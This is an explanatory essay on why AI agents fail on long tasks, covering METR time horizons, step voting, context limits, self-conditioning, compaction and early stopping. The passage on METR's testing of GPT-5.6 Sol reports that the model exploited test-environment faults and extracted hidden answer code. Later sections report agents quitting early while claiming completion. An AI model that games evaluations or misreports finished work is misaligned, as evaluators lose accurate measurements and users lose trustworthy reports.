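In METR's data, a falling hazard rate means that agents fail long tasks less often than their results on short tasks would predict. This can happen even if no agent ever becomes more reliable during a run. The data can't show whether agents do, because the curves use only each task's length and whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong.

Mixing easy and hard tasks is enough to make an agent's success rate fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate would predict. Suppose that an agent succeeds at 99% of steps in half of the tasks and at 90% of steps in the other half. For tasks of 10 steps, its success rates are 90% and 35%, which average 63%. For tasks of 50 steps, they are 61% and 0.5%, which average about 30%. Extrapolating from the 63% with a constant hazard rate would give only 10% at 50 steps. The agent does three times as well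 because nearly all of its successes on long tasks come from the easy half. Ord had already warned, in a footnote to a 2025 paper, that mixing tasks could hide a constant hazard rate in this way.

The average can even hide a hazard rate that rises within each run. Suppose the chance of failure at each step of the easy tasks climbs steadily from 0.5% at the first step to 1.5% at the fiftieth. The averages are then 64% and 30%, almost the same as before. To find out whether an agent makes more errors as it goes on, an evaluator has to record where each run fails, as the studies of long context do.

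In METR's data, tasks of similar length differ widely in how often a model succeeds at them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, a 2025 model with a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If all these tasks carried the same risk per minute, GPT-5 would succeed in between 40% and 63% of runs on each, and no more than about 6% of tasks would show six successes, or six failures, in a row.

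So most of GPT-5's failures on these tasks were not random slips that could have happened on any task of that length. Some of the tasks it always failed may contain a step it couldn't do. Others may have so many risky steps that success was very unlikely. Errors would still be compounding in those tasks, but at a much higher error rate than the average suggests.

### METR's latest time horizons

The reference page Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons from METR's data file as of October 6, 2026. METR had last logged an update to the figures in May. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, and the last column divides the 50% horizon by the 80% horizon.

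| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 6.3 |
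| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 |

A constant hazard rate predicts a ratio of about 3, the hardest-step curve predicts 4, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts 6.6. All six models have ratios above 4. This is further evidence against a constant hazard rate, but not strong evidence, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve and the confidence intervals are wide.

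Newer models can do longer tasks. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. Drawing on a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal also reports that METR has added much longer tasks and that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

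METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. Ord pointed out in a 2025 essay that if the horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor, the hazard rate must have fallen by that factor at every length. Hamilton's fits are consistent with this, since k hardly changed as models improved. Agents have become less likely to fail on short and long tasks alike, and do not seem to have gained a separate skill at long ones. Metavert puts the horizon's doubling time at about 129 days. If that continued, it would take a little over two years with a constant hazard rate, or about three and a half years with the Weibull curve, for agents to reach 99% reliability at the length they can complete half the time today.

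METR warns that its tasks are mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are cleaner than most real work. The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents usually work several times faster. METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable on the suite behind the table, and Metavert notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

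Cheating can change the result far more. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if the runs with cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

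The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for those. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

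Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. This is a problem for treating human minutes as steps. If each minute carried the same risk, an agent that succeeds at 90% of three-minute tasks would succeed at only 35% of 30-minute tasks, but the actual difference is small. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time, and it increases much more from 30 minutes to five hours than from three minutes to 30.

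A long list of unrelated jobs shouldn't count as a long task. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or agents could do them at once. An agent could easily fail to get all 1,000 right, but that would show only that its error rate on one-hour problems is above zero. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that can be understood only by knowing what was tried before.

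### Voting on every step

If the problem is many small random errors, repeating each step should help. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and it does every step three times and takes the majority answer. A step now goes wrong only if at least two of the three attempts do, which happens about three times in 10,000. The task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of making no errors rises from 69 steps to about 2,300.

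Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues took this idea much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system made a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model even by 2025 standards. The call received the current position and the previous move, but no earlier moves.

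For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The mathematics is simple if only two answers compete, a right one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones and the swapped one has k fewer, so the first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. The same is true of every such pair, so the chance that the vote picks the right answer is

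1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and the chance of getting all n steps right is that number to the nth power.

Suppose each answer is right 99.8% of the time. Without voting, a million-move game would contain about 2,100 errors. If an answer needs to lead by two votes, the system makes an error about once in 250,000 moves and completes the game 1.5% of the time. If it needs to lead by three, the system makes an error about once in 124 million moves and completes the game 99% of the time, using slightly more than three answers per move on average. Requiring a lead of four would make errors another 499 times rarer, so longer tasks need few extra answers per move.

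Meyerson and colleagues put a rule for choosing the next move in the prompt, so the model didn't have to plan. Under this rule, the model moves the smallest disc one peg along in a fixed direction if the previous move didn't involve that disc. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc in place. People had already divided the puzzle into a million tiny decisions, each with one correct answer. The result is strong evidence that a system can execute a very long plan without error, but it doesn't show that an agent can make such a plan.

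Few tasks can be divided up like this. In the sales report, the system could compare the totals from several attempts, but two good summaries will rarely use the same words, so it would need some other way to decide whether they agree. Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one, so it can remove random slips but makes consistent mistakes more likely. Suppose the model misunderstands the request and leaves cancelled orders in the table in 60% of its attempts. Requiring a lead of three votes would lower the success rate on that step from 40% to 23%.

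### How much of the gap compounding explains

Compounding explains the drop from 100% to the product baseline. In the sales report, the agent falls 60 points short of 100%. Compounding accounts for 26 of those points, and something else must explain the other 34.

In other cases, compounding alone can explain the failures. Multiplying the segment pass rates in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* gives almost exactly the success rates it reports over six segments. On longer tasks, compounding can explain very low success rates even when every step looks easy. An agent with 95% accuracy per step would finish fewer than 1% of 100-step tasks.

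No formula yet predicts how reliable agents in general will be on long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists whether such a formula is possible as an open problem. For a particular agent, though, an evaluator can calculate the step accuracy implied by its whole-task success rate, s^(1/n) for a success rate s over n steps, and compare it with the accuracy measured on separate steps. If the two match, the obvious remedy is more accurate steps or better checks. If the implied accuracy is well below the measured one, as in the sales report (86% against 95%), the long task is making the steps harder or adding work that the step tests left out.

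## Context limits and a model's own earlier mistakes

The sales agent does worse on the full job than its separate step tests predict. One difference is the text in the model's context window. A step test gives the model a short prompt, but by step 6 of the full job, the window also holds all the query output and everything the model has written so far, including its mistakes.

People use "context limit" for four different problems:

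- The model uses long input poorly. The rule about cancelled orders is still in the window, but the model overlooks it among pages of query output.
- The model's earlier mistakes mislead it. After one faulty query, another becomes more likely.
- The model runs out of output allowance, which is the maximum length of a single reply. The report stops halfway through.
- The model runs out of context window. The harness drops or summarises the early part of the record, and the rule about cancelled orders disappears.

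A larger context window solves only the last problem. It can worsen the problems caused by long input and earlier mistakes, because it lets more of both build up.

### The running-sum experiment

In the running-sum task of Sinha and colleagues, described earlier, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn but had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A small, constant error rate would not compound this quickly. Even a model that gets each turn right only 97% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 23 turns without an error.

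Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had reached, so the fall wasn't caused by earlier wrong totals carrying over into later ones.

They considered two explanations, the growing length of the history and the mistakes in it. To separate them, they replaced the model's real history with one they had written in the same format, choosing what share of the earlier answers were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is down even when every earlier answer is correct, the length caused the drop. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises is due to the mistakes, because the length hasn't changed.

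Both effects appeared. With a fully correct history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than on the first turn. This loss shrank as models got larger and nearly vanished in models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). But even those models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, got worse as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suspect it comes from training models to predict the most likely next piece of text, since a record full of errors is most likely to continue with another error.

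With reasoning switched on, however, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of the history was wrong, even when all of it was. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, had weakened their tendency to continue the pattern in front of them. Another is that these models discard their reasoning after each turn and start afresh. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to work step by step did not remove the effect of earlier mistakes.

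The researchers also tried three remedies on ordinary models:

- Telling the model to recheck its total each turn helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled the window sooner and accuracy then fell more sharply.
- Showing the model only its most recent turns helped more, and the fewer it saw, the better it did. This works because the latest total contains everything the next turn needs, which is rarely true of real jobs.
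- Taking a majority vote on each turn barely helped Gemma 3 12B. The million-move Towers of Hanoi system of Meyerson and colleagues gained far more from voting, perhaps because each of its calls saw only the current position and the previous move, so the votes did not share a long and faulty history.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, as mentioned earlier, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 432, Grok 4 with 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 120. Without reasoning, even the largest models they tested failed at more than about six. These figures are for models from 2025 and are a poor guide to current ones. The 2026 studies below retest the effect of earlier mistakes but do not repeat this measurement.

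### Do reasoning models escape their mistakes?

The evidence that reasoning removes self-conditioning comes from one family of models, on a task where the model can ignore its old answers and add up the numbers again. Results on other tasks are less encouraging.

*Contextual Drag* (2026) put failed attempts at competition maths problems into the context of reasoning models. On problems from a 2024 competition, GPT-OSS-120B scored 66% when it answered directly and 44% with the failed attempts in its context. Nemotron-32B's score fell from 84% to 63%. These results may differ from those of the running-sum task because a failed attempt at a maths problem contains an argument that the model may adopt, whereas a wrong total is only a number.

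Models also tend to repeat the particular mistake they have seen. *Pigeonholing* (2026) gave seven open-weight models multiple-choice science questions with wrong answers already in the conversation. When the models answered incorrectly, they chose one of those wrong answers more than 75% of the time. If the conversation contained one of three possible wrong answers, chance alone would produce a match about a third of the time.

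An early mistake can mislead a reasoning model even within a single stretch of reasoning. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. In the failures it analysed, the model made an early mistake, such as misreading the screen, and more than four fifths of its reasoning built on that mistake. Invented observations appeared in 58% of the shortest quarter of the reasoning traces and 85% of the longest quarter. Harder puzzles may produce both longer reasoning and more inventions, so this doesn't prove that the length caused the inventions.

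Reasoning helps with some kinds of error. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recover from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation. But ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a logic benchmark that the study classifies as pattern matching. Evaluators therefore can't assume that using a reasoning model protects an agent from its own mistakes.

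### Failed actions in an agent's record

Agents that use tools leave failed actions and the resulting error messages in their records. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that repeated or built on an earlier mistake. They found this pattern in about 48% of the failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulator), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 20% on GAIA (general assistance). These are rough judgements, and they can't show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

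*The Cost of Failure* (2026) points out that harder tasks lead to both more errors and fewer successes, so the two would go together even if errors in an agent's history did no harm. To test whether they do harm, the paper inserted failed actions into an agent's history on ALFWorld, left the simulated house unchanged, and compared the results with matched runs whose histories were unaltered. One failed action lowered success by 4 to 5 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8 to 9. A few such errors would explain only part of the sales agent's 34-point shortfall.

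*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models often become more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail, and traces this to the exact text of the failed call. Many harnesses quote the call again in the error message, which made repetition about twice as likely. After the same call had failed twice, the effect was about 28 times as strong. The harness could therefore describe the failure instead of quoting the call.

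Deleting a failure from the record can backfire if its effects remain elsewhere, as *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) argues. The running-sum task avoids this problem because a mistake there changes nothing outside the record. But suppose a harness deletes the sales agent's faulty query from the record and leaves the faulty table in the database. The agent will then build on the table with no sign that anything is wrong. An accurate note about the mistake may work better than deletion. The same paper cites an experiment in which agents corrected 78.7% of errors when their record contained a correct hint, 46.3% when it contained a placebo, and 35.6% when it contained neither.

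### Long histories without mistakes

Long input can worsen a model's performance even when none of it is wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) lists experiments in which models did worse on an unchanged task as the input grew, including one in which the added text was only blank space. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls the loss of accurate recall in long contexts "context rot" and offers two reasons for it. One is that a language model relates every token to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs. The other is that training data contains fewer long texts than short ones. Anthropic describes a gradual decline rather than a sudden failure at some length.

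Chung, Zhang and colleagues measured how a long history affects agents that browse live websites in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025). They split each of 56 tasks in two, so that the second half made sense only to an agent that remembered the first. For example, an agent might look for hotels near an airport and later for restaurants "near that airport". Between the halves, the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history reached 25,000 to 150,000 tokens.

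The agents completed 40–50% of the tasks when no records were inserted. At 150,000 tokens, o4-mini's success rate fell from 46% to 21% and GPT-4.1's from 44% to 3%. Most failed runs hit the step limit, often because the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work. In many others, the agent continued the last inserted task instead of the one it had just received.

The inserted records lengthened the context and also left the agent on an unrelated website at the start of the second half, so it had to remember where to return. Without them, it was still on the right site. We can roughly separate these effects by counting only the runs in which the agent returned to the right site. In those runs, Claude 3.7 completed 48% of the tasks, which is within the range for runs without insertions, so nearly all its loss may come from failing to return. GPT-4.1 completed only 25%, well below its original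 44%, so it also worked less well after returning. All four models are now old, and the researchers chose tasks that Claude models had already solved, so the rates themselves don't carry over to other agents.

Newer tests show similar problems. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), agents with longer contexts more often missed explicit requirements, such as a set format, and sometimes stopped too soon. They also miscopied data. One agent read a vibration measurement as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Wang and colleagues sorted failures in more than 3,100 runs of agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, and found that planning and memory failures made up a larger share as tasks got longer. A language model assigned most of the categories, but it agreed well with people on a sample.

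Splitting information across a conversation can also lower a model's performance. Philippe Laban's team gave models the same information either in one prompt or over several messages. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a 33% drop from splitting in models from GPT-5 onward, compared with 39% in earlier ones. Because the information is the same, its length can't explain much of the loss. When the information arrives in pieces, the model may respond before it has all the facts, and its early guesses then stay in the context.

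### Step count or context length?

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that agents fail on long tasks because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. The study gave nine models simple jobs, such as updating account balances or applying a series of edits to a short piece of text. The jobs had two to 32 steps, and the models did them in three ways:

- In the natural version, one instruction arrived per turn and the model saw its full history.
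- In the compressed version, the instructions arrived the same way, but the model saw only recent turns and a short record of the current state.
- In the padded version, all the instructions arrived in a single prompt.

Models did best in the natural version. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% in the natural version, 50% in the compressed one and 33% in the padded one. Mittal reasons that compressing the context should have helped if its length were the problem.

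But Mittal acknowledges that compression also removed information the agent had generated, including "the scaffold of its own prior reasoning". In the running-sum task, shortening the history helped because the model needed only the latest total. Shortening can hurt when it removes something the model needs, even if the model handles long text badly. The padded version doesn't show whether length is harmful either, because despite its name it delivers the same instructions together and adds no filler. A direct test would keep the steps and the useful information fixed and add irrelevant text, as Chung and colleagues did between their two halves. Mittal's result is therefore good evidence that careless shortening hurts, but it only weakly supports the claim that length is harmless.

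The models are also all older ones, such as GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1, with no recent frontier model among them. In another task, the agents called a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. With two links, seven of the nine models had perfect scores (according to the paper's text, eight were at or near ceiling). With 16 links, none scored above 33%. Every score in the table for this task is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per score, so a single figure could be off by 20 points or more.

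Mittal's forecast for longer tasks does not follow from the study's own law, the pⁿ formula described earlier. Mittal gives the average success rate per step as 0.61, which predicts about 2% success at eight steps, but reports 42%. Reaching 42% would require a rate of about 0.90 per step, and the forecast of 24% at 100 steps would require about 0.986, so no single rate fits both. Averaging separate forecasts for each model and task could produce numbers like these, since a few nearly perfect cases would keep the average high, but Mittal reports using the mean rate.

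Accuracy per step also fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, which a constant error rate can't explain. Self-conditioning or trouble with long input could have caused the drop. If the study counted a step as wrong whenever an earlier error had already spoiled the result, the drop could also come from counting the same mistakes repeatedly.

### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

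In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, started an argument about whether failure on long puzzles shows that models can't reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could gradually make larger. These included the Towers of Hanoi and River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without leaving anyone unprotected among rivals.

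Accuracy on every puzzle fell to nearly zero above a certain size. The collapse began at seven or eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference. The researchers concluded that reasoning models have trouble following exact logical steps and may face a fundamental limit.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the failures to the test's design. A full list of moves for a large Towers of Hanoi puzzle would exceed the output limit, and in another person's replication a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so models were marked wrong for not solving an unsolvable puzzle. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves Towers of Hanoi with 15 discs, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though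 the number of trials was small.

Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Towers of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs, but the collapse remained. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the eight-disc solution takes about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000. In the revised paper, Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. But the first wrong move in the eight-disc puzzle typically came around move 40 of 255, which is early for a model to start saving space. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested puzzles of up to eight discs with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no reply reached it.

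Output limits therefore don't explain most of the failures, but the models may still have been able to reason. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models knew the plan but failed to execute it, since they followed it correctly for many moves before making a mistake. This would explain why supplying the method didn't help. Lawsen's programs also support this argument, although the solution to this puzzle is so well known that the models may have memorised it.

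A constant error rate per move can't explain the collapse either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, which takes 31 moves. If it solved 95% of those puzzles, the same error rate would let it solve about two thirds of the eight-disc ones, but its accuracy there was close to zero. Something about the larger puzzle made each move harder. The execution account fits River Crossing less well. Models failed that puzzle with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and Claude made its first error at about the fourth or fifth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions are rare in training data.

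*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, put the best strategy in the prompt and compared three ways of solving the puzzles: writing the whole solution in one reply, restarting from the current position whenever the model stopped, and making each move in a separate call that showed only the current position. Separate calls usually worked best. They beat restarts, which keep the context from growing indefinitely but still let the model see its own recent moves. Pushkin and Abbé conclude that isolating the moves matters more than keeping the context short.

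GPT-5.2 was an exception, doing better on larger puzzles with restarts than with separate calls. In Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps two rows of counters, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini each got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time, which voting can't fix. But when GPT-5.2 reached a hard position partway through a correct sequence, it often continued correctly. Self-conditioning helps in this case, because a model with correct work in its context tends to produce more of it.

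Pushkin and Abbé used this to improve the results. When separate attempts at a move disagreed, their system had the model predict eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions, then took a vote on the disputed move. With this method, o4-mini solved Checkers Jumping with up to 13 counters a side, whereas it failed beyond 11 with strictly separate calls.

### What compaction loses

When a long job fills the context window, the harness usually compacts the record, replacing it with a summary. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the model writes the summary, keeping design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details and dropping redundant tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently.

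Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can remove details whose importance becomes clear only later. In the sales report, a summary might record that the October orders have been extracted but not whether they include cancelled ones. Step 4 would then start from a record that looks complete but lacks a crucial fact. Anthropic considers it safest to clear old tool results first, since the agent seldom needs the raw output again. But in *SkillHorizon*, agents' first attempts passed less often when a summary had replaced the outputs they needed.

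A fault in compaction can look like a fault in the model. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents to work at a command line, describes a training run in which the length allowed for summaries didn't match the space available, so 98.3% of attempts to summarise the full history failed and the harness kept only a short fragment instead. The agents repeated finished work, and their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. Training continued without any obvious failure, and the extra turns could have been mistaken for useful work or for the effect of a flawed reward. *T1* recommends checking what the agent still remembers after each compaction before changing the training.

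Agents can repeat themselves even without such a fault. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) found that 42.6% of a Kimi-based agent's tool-use steps were repetitive on a benchmark of difficult web searches. It trained a second model to manage the agent's record. In successful runs, this manager often kept a short message just after the user's request, listing the requirements, the ones still unmet, the useful evidence, and the candidates and searches that had already failed. With it, the Kimi agent ran out of steps much less often. The manager had no instructions about what to record, but it learned to keep the failed searches in view so that the agent would not repeat them.

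## Lack of effort and stopping early

A model may also do worse on a long job because it puts less work into each part, even though it is able to get each part right. For example, the sales agent might run a second query to check its result when its whole task is to subtract refunds, but skip that check when it does the full job. This can happen even if the context window is nearly empty and contains no mistakes.

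"Effort" here means what a model does, such as how many checks it runs or how long it works before handing in a result. The word implies nothing about feelings.

### The block-building test

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure effort separately from ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal".

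In the experiment, models worked in a text-based world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure, pick up and stack blocks by writing commands. Each measurement had a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. The instructions explained this and stated that the model could measure any number of times.

Repeating a measurement quickly reduces errors. If one block is 8 cm tall and another is 7 cm, a single reading of each will put them in the wrong order about 17% of the time. Averaging nine readings of each cuts this to about 0.2%.

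The researchers set four tasks and tested the abilities that each one requires as separate subtasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Subtasks tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
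| Plan and execute | Do the same and then build the towers, while some actions go wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes appears | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

They then simulated how well each model would do if it used its abilities fully. For the information-gathering task, the simulation worked like this:

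1. Take the true heights of the blocks from one of the model's real runs.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from the errors the model made when estimating heights was its only task.
3. Choose the two blocks that now look tallest, and record their true combined height.

Averaging 10,000 repetitions gives the tower height that the model should reach if it measures as carefully as it does in the separate test. The researchers also calculated the average height of a tower made from two randomly chosen blocks. The goal-directedness ratio compares the model's real towers with both figures:

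goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

For example, suppose there are four blocks of 6, 7, 8 and 9 cm, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. If the simulation predicts an average tower of 16.8 cm but the model's real towers average 16.2 cm, the model has gained 1.2 cm over random choice out of a predicted 1.8 cm, a ratio of about 0.67. The best possible tower, 17 cm, isn't in the formula, so a model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows. The product baseline uses the same idea, but a simulation can handle towers that are only slightly too short.

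### What the block-building test found

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most failed to use their abilities fully on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest ratios. Even they seemed to fall a little short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the margins of error were too wide to be certain.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure each several times. It started building anyway, and its towers were not the best possible.

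A longer context didn't explain the drop. The researchers checked this by having the Gemini models estimate each block's height in turn within a single conversation before building. The context was at least as long as in the ordinary task, but the models generally did better. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some versions, and the researchers didn't run this check on the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

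Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" led to taller towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter led to shorter ones, especially with five blocks. But even with encouragement, its towers were far shorter than the simulation predicted.

Performance dropped less on some steps than it did on measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash built a planned arrangement about as well within the larger task as when building was the only task. Everitt and colleagues suggest that models may be less hasty with a step at the end. However, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did no better than the other models in the larger task, even though they almost never made a mistake when they only had to build.

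Anything that makes the whole task go worse than the separate tests predict lowers the ratio, including poor planning, so a low ratio doesn't prove low effort. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always identified the right steps, which were to measure first and then compare arrangements. But in the three tasks that involved choosing an arrangement, the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. The number of measurements is more direct evidence of effort than the ratio, because a model can take another measurement just by repeating the command it has just used.

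The ratio can also fail to detect low effort. If a model already cuts corners in the separate tests, the researchers will underestimate its ability, and the ratio will be too high.

All eight models date from early 2025 or before. The researchers also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), tested one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on navigating a grid. The model pursued its goal fairly consistently, though objects that looked like goals could distract it. The study examined the model's behaviour and internal states but didn't compare whole tasks with separately tested steps, so it can't show whether newer models use more of their abilities. The best recent evidence on effort comes from measuring how long agents keep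 working.

### Stopping with time left

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents up to 12 hours to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper by writing all the code themselves. The benchmark has 20 papers, and a language model grades each attempt by the weighted share of requirements met. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, reporting either that they had finished or that they had run into a problem they couldn't solve.

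The researchers then built a second agent that couldn't end its run early and whose instructions encouraged it to work in small steps. They tried it with three of their six models.

| Model | Basic agent | Agent that couldn't finish early |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

o1's score nearly doubled and o3-mini's more than tripled, so both had been leaving a lot of achievable work undone. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell. It had rarely stopped early, so it had less to gain, and Starace and colleagues suspect that the new instructions suited OpenAI's models better. The second agent changed both the instructions and the ability to stop, so it is impossible to tell how much of o1's gain came from each.

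Raising o1's time limit from 12 hours to 36 did little to improve its score, which was 26.0% with the longer limit. Most of its progress came in the first hour. On three of the papers, o1 scored 26.6%, while the best of three attempts by people who had or were studying for a machine-learning PhD reached 41.4% after 48 hours. Stopping early therefore explained part of o1's low score, but something else also limited its score when it could not stop early.

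Newer models also stop early. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed recorded runs of models such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on two benchmarks of long technical tasks. Both benchmarks keep an agent's best result, so working longer can't lower its score. On AutoLab, which allows 2 to 12 hours per task, agents chose to stop in 66% of runs, typically after about a third of the time allowed. On FrontierSWE, which allows 20 hours, 77% of runs ended early, typically after about half the time.

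The agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had raised their score. They didn't seem to stop because they had run out of improvements to make. On AutoLab, the last submission before a stop was a new best only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other submissions in the same runs. Agents claimed to have completed the task in 87% of their final messages and mentioned time in only 3%.

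To estimate what the agents lost by stopping early, Zheng and colleagues found other runs by the same model on the same task that had similar scores at the stopping point but kept going. By the deadline, these runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. The runs that continued may have had better prospects not reflected in their scores, but the gain on AutoLab was just as large when the researchers also matched the runs on recent progress.

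They also calculated that starting a fresh run whenever an agent quit, and keeping the best result, would have added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE within the same time limits.

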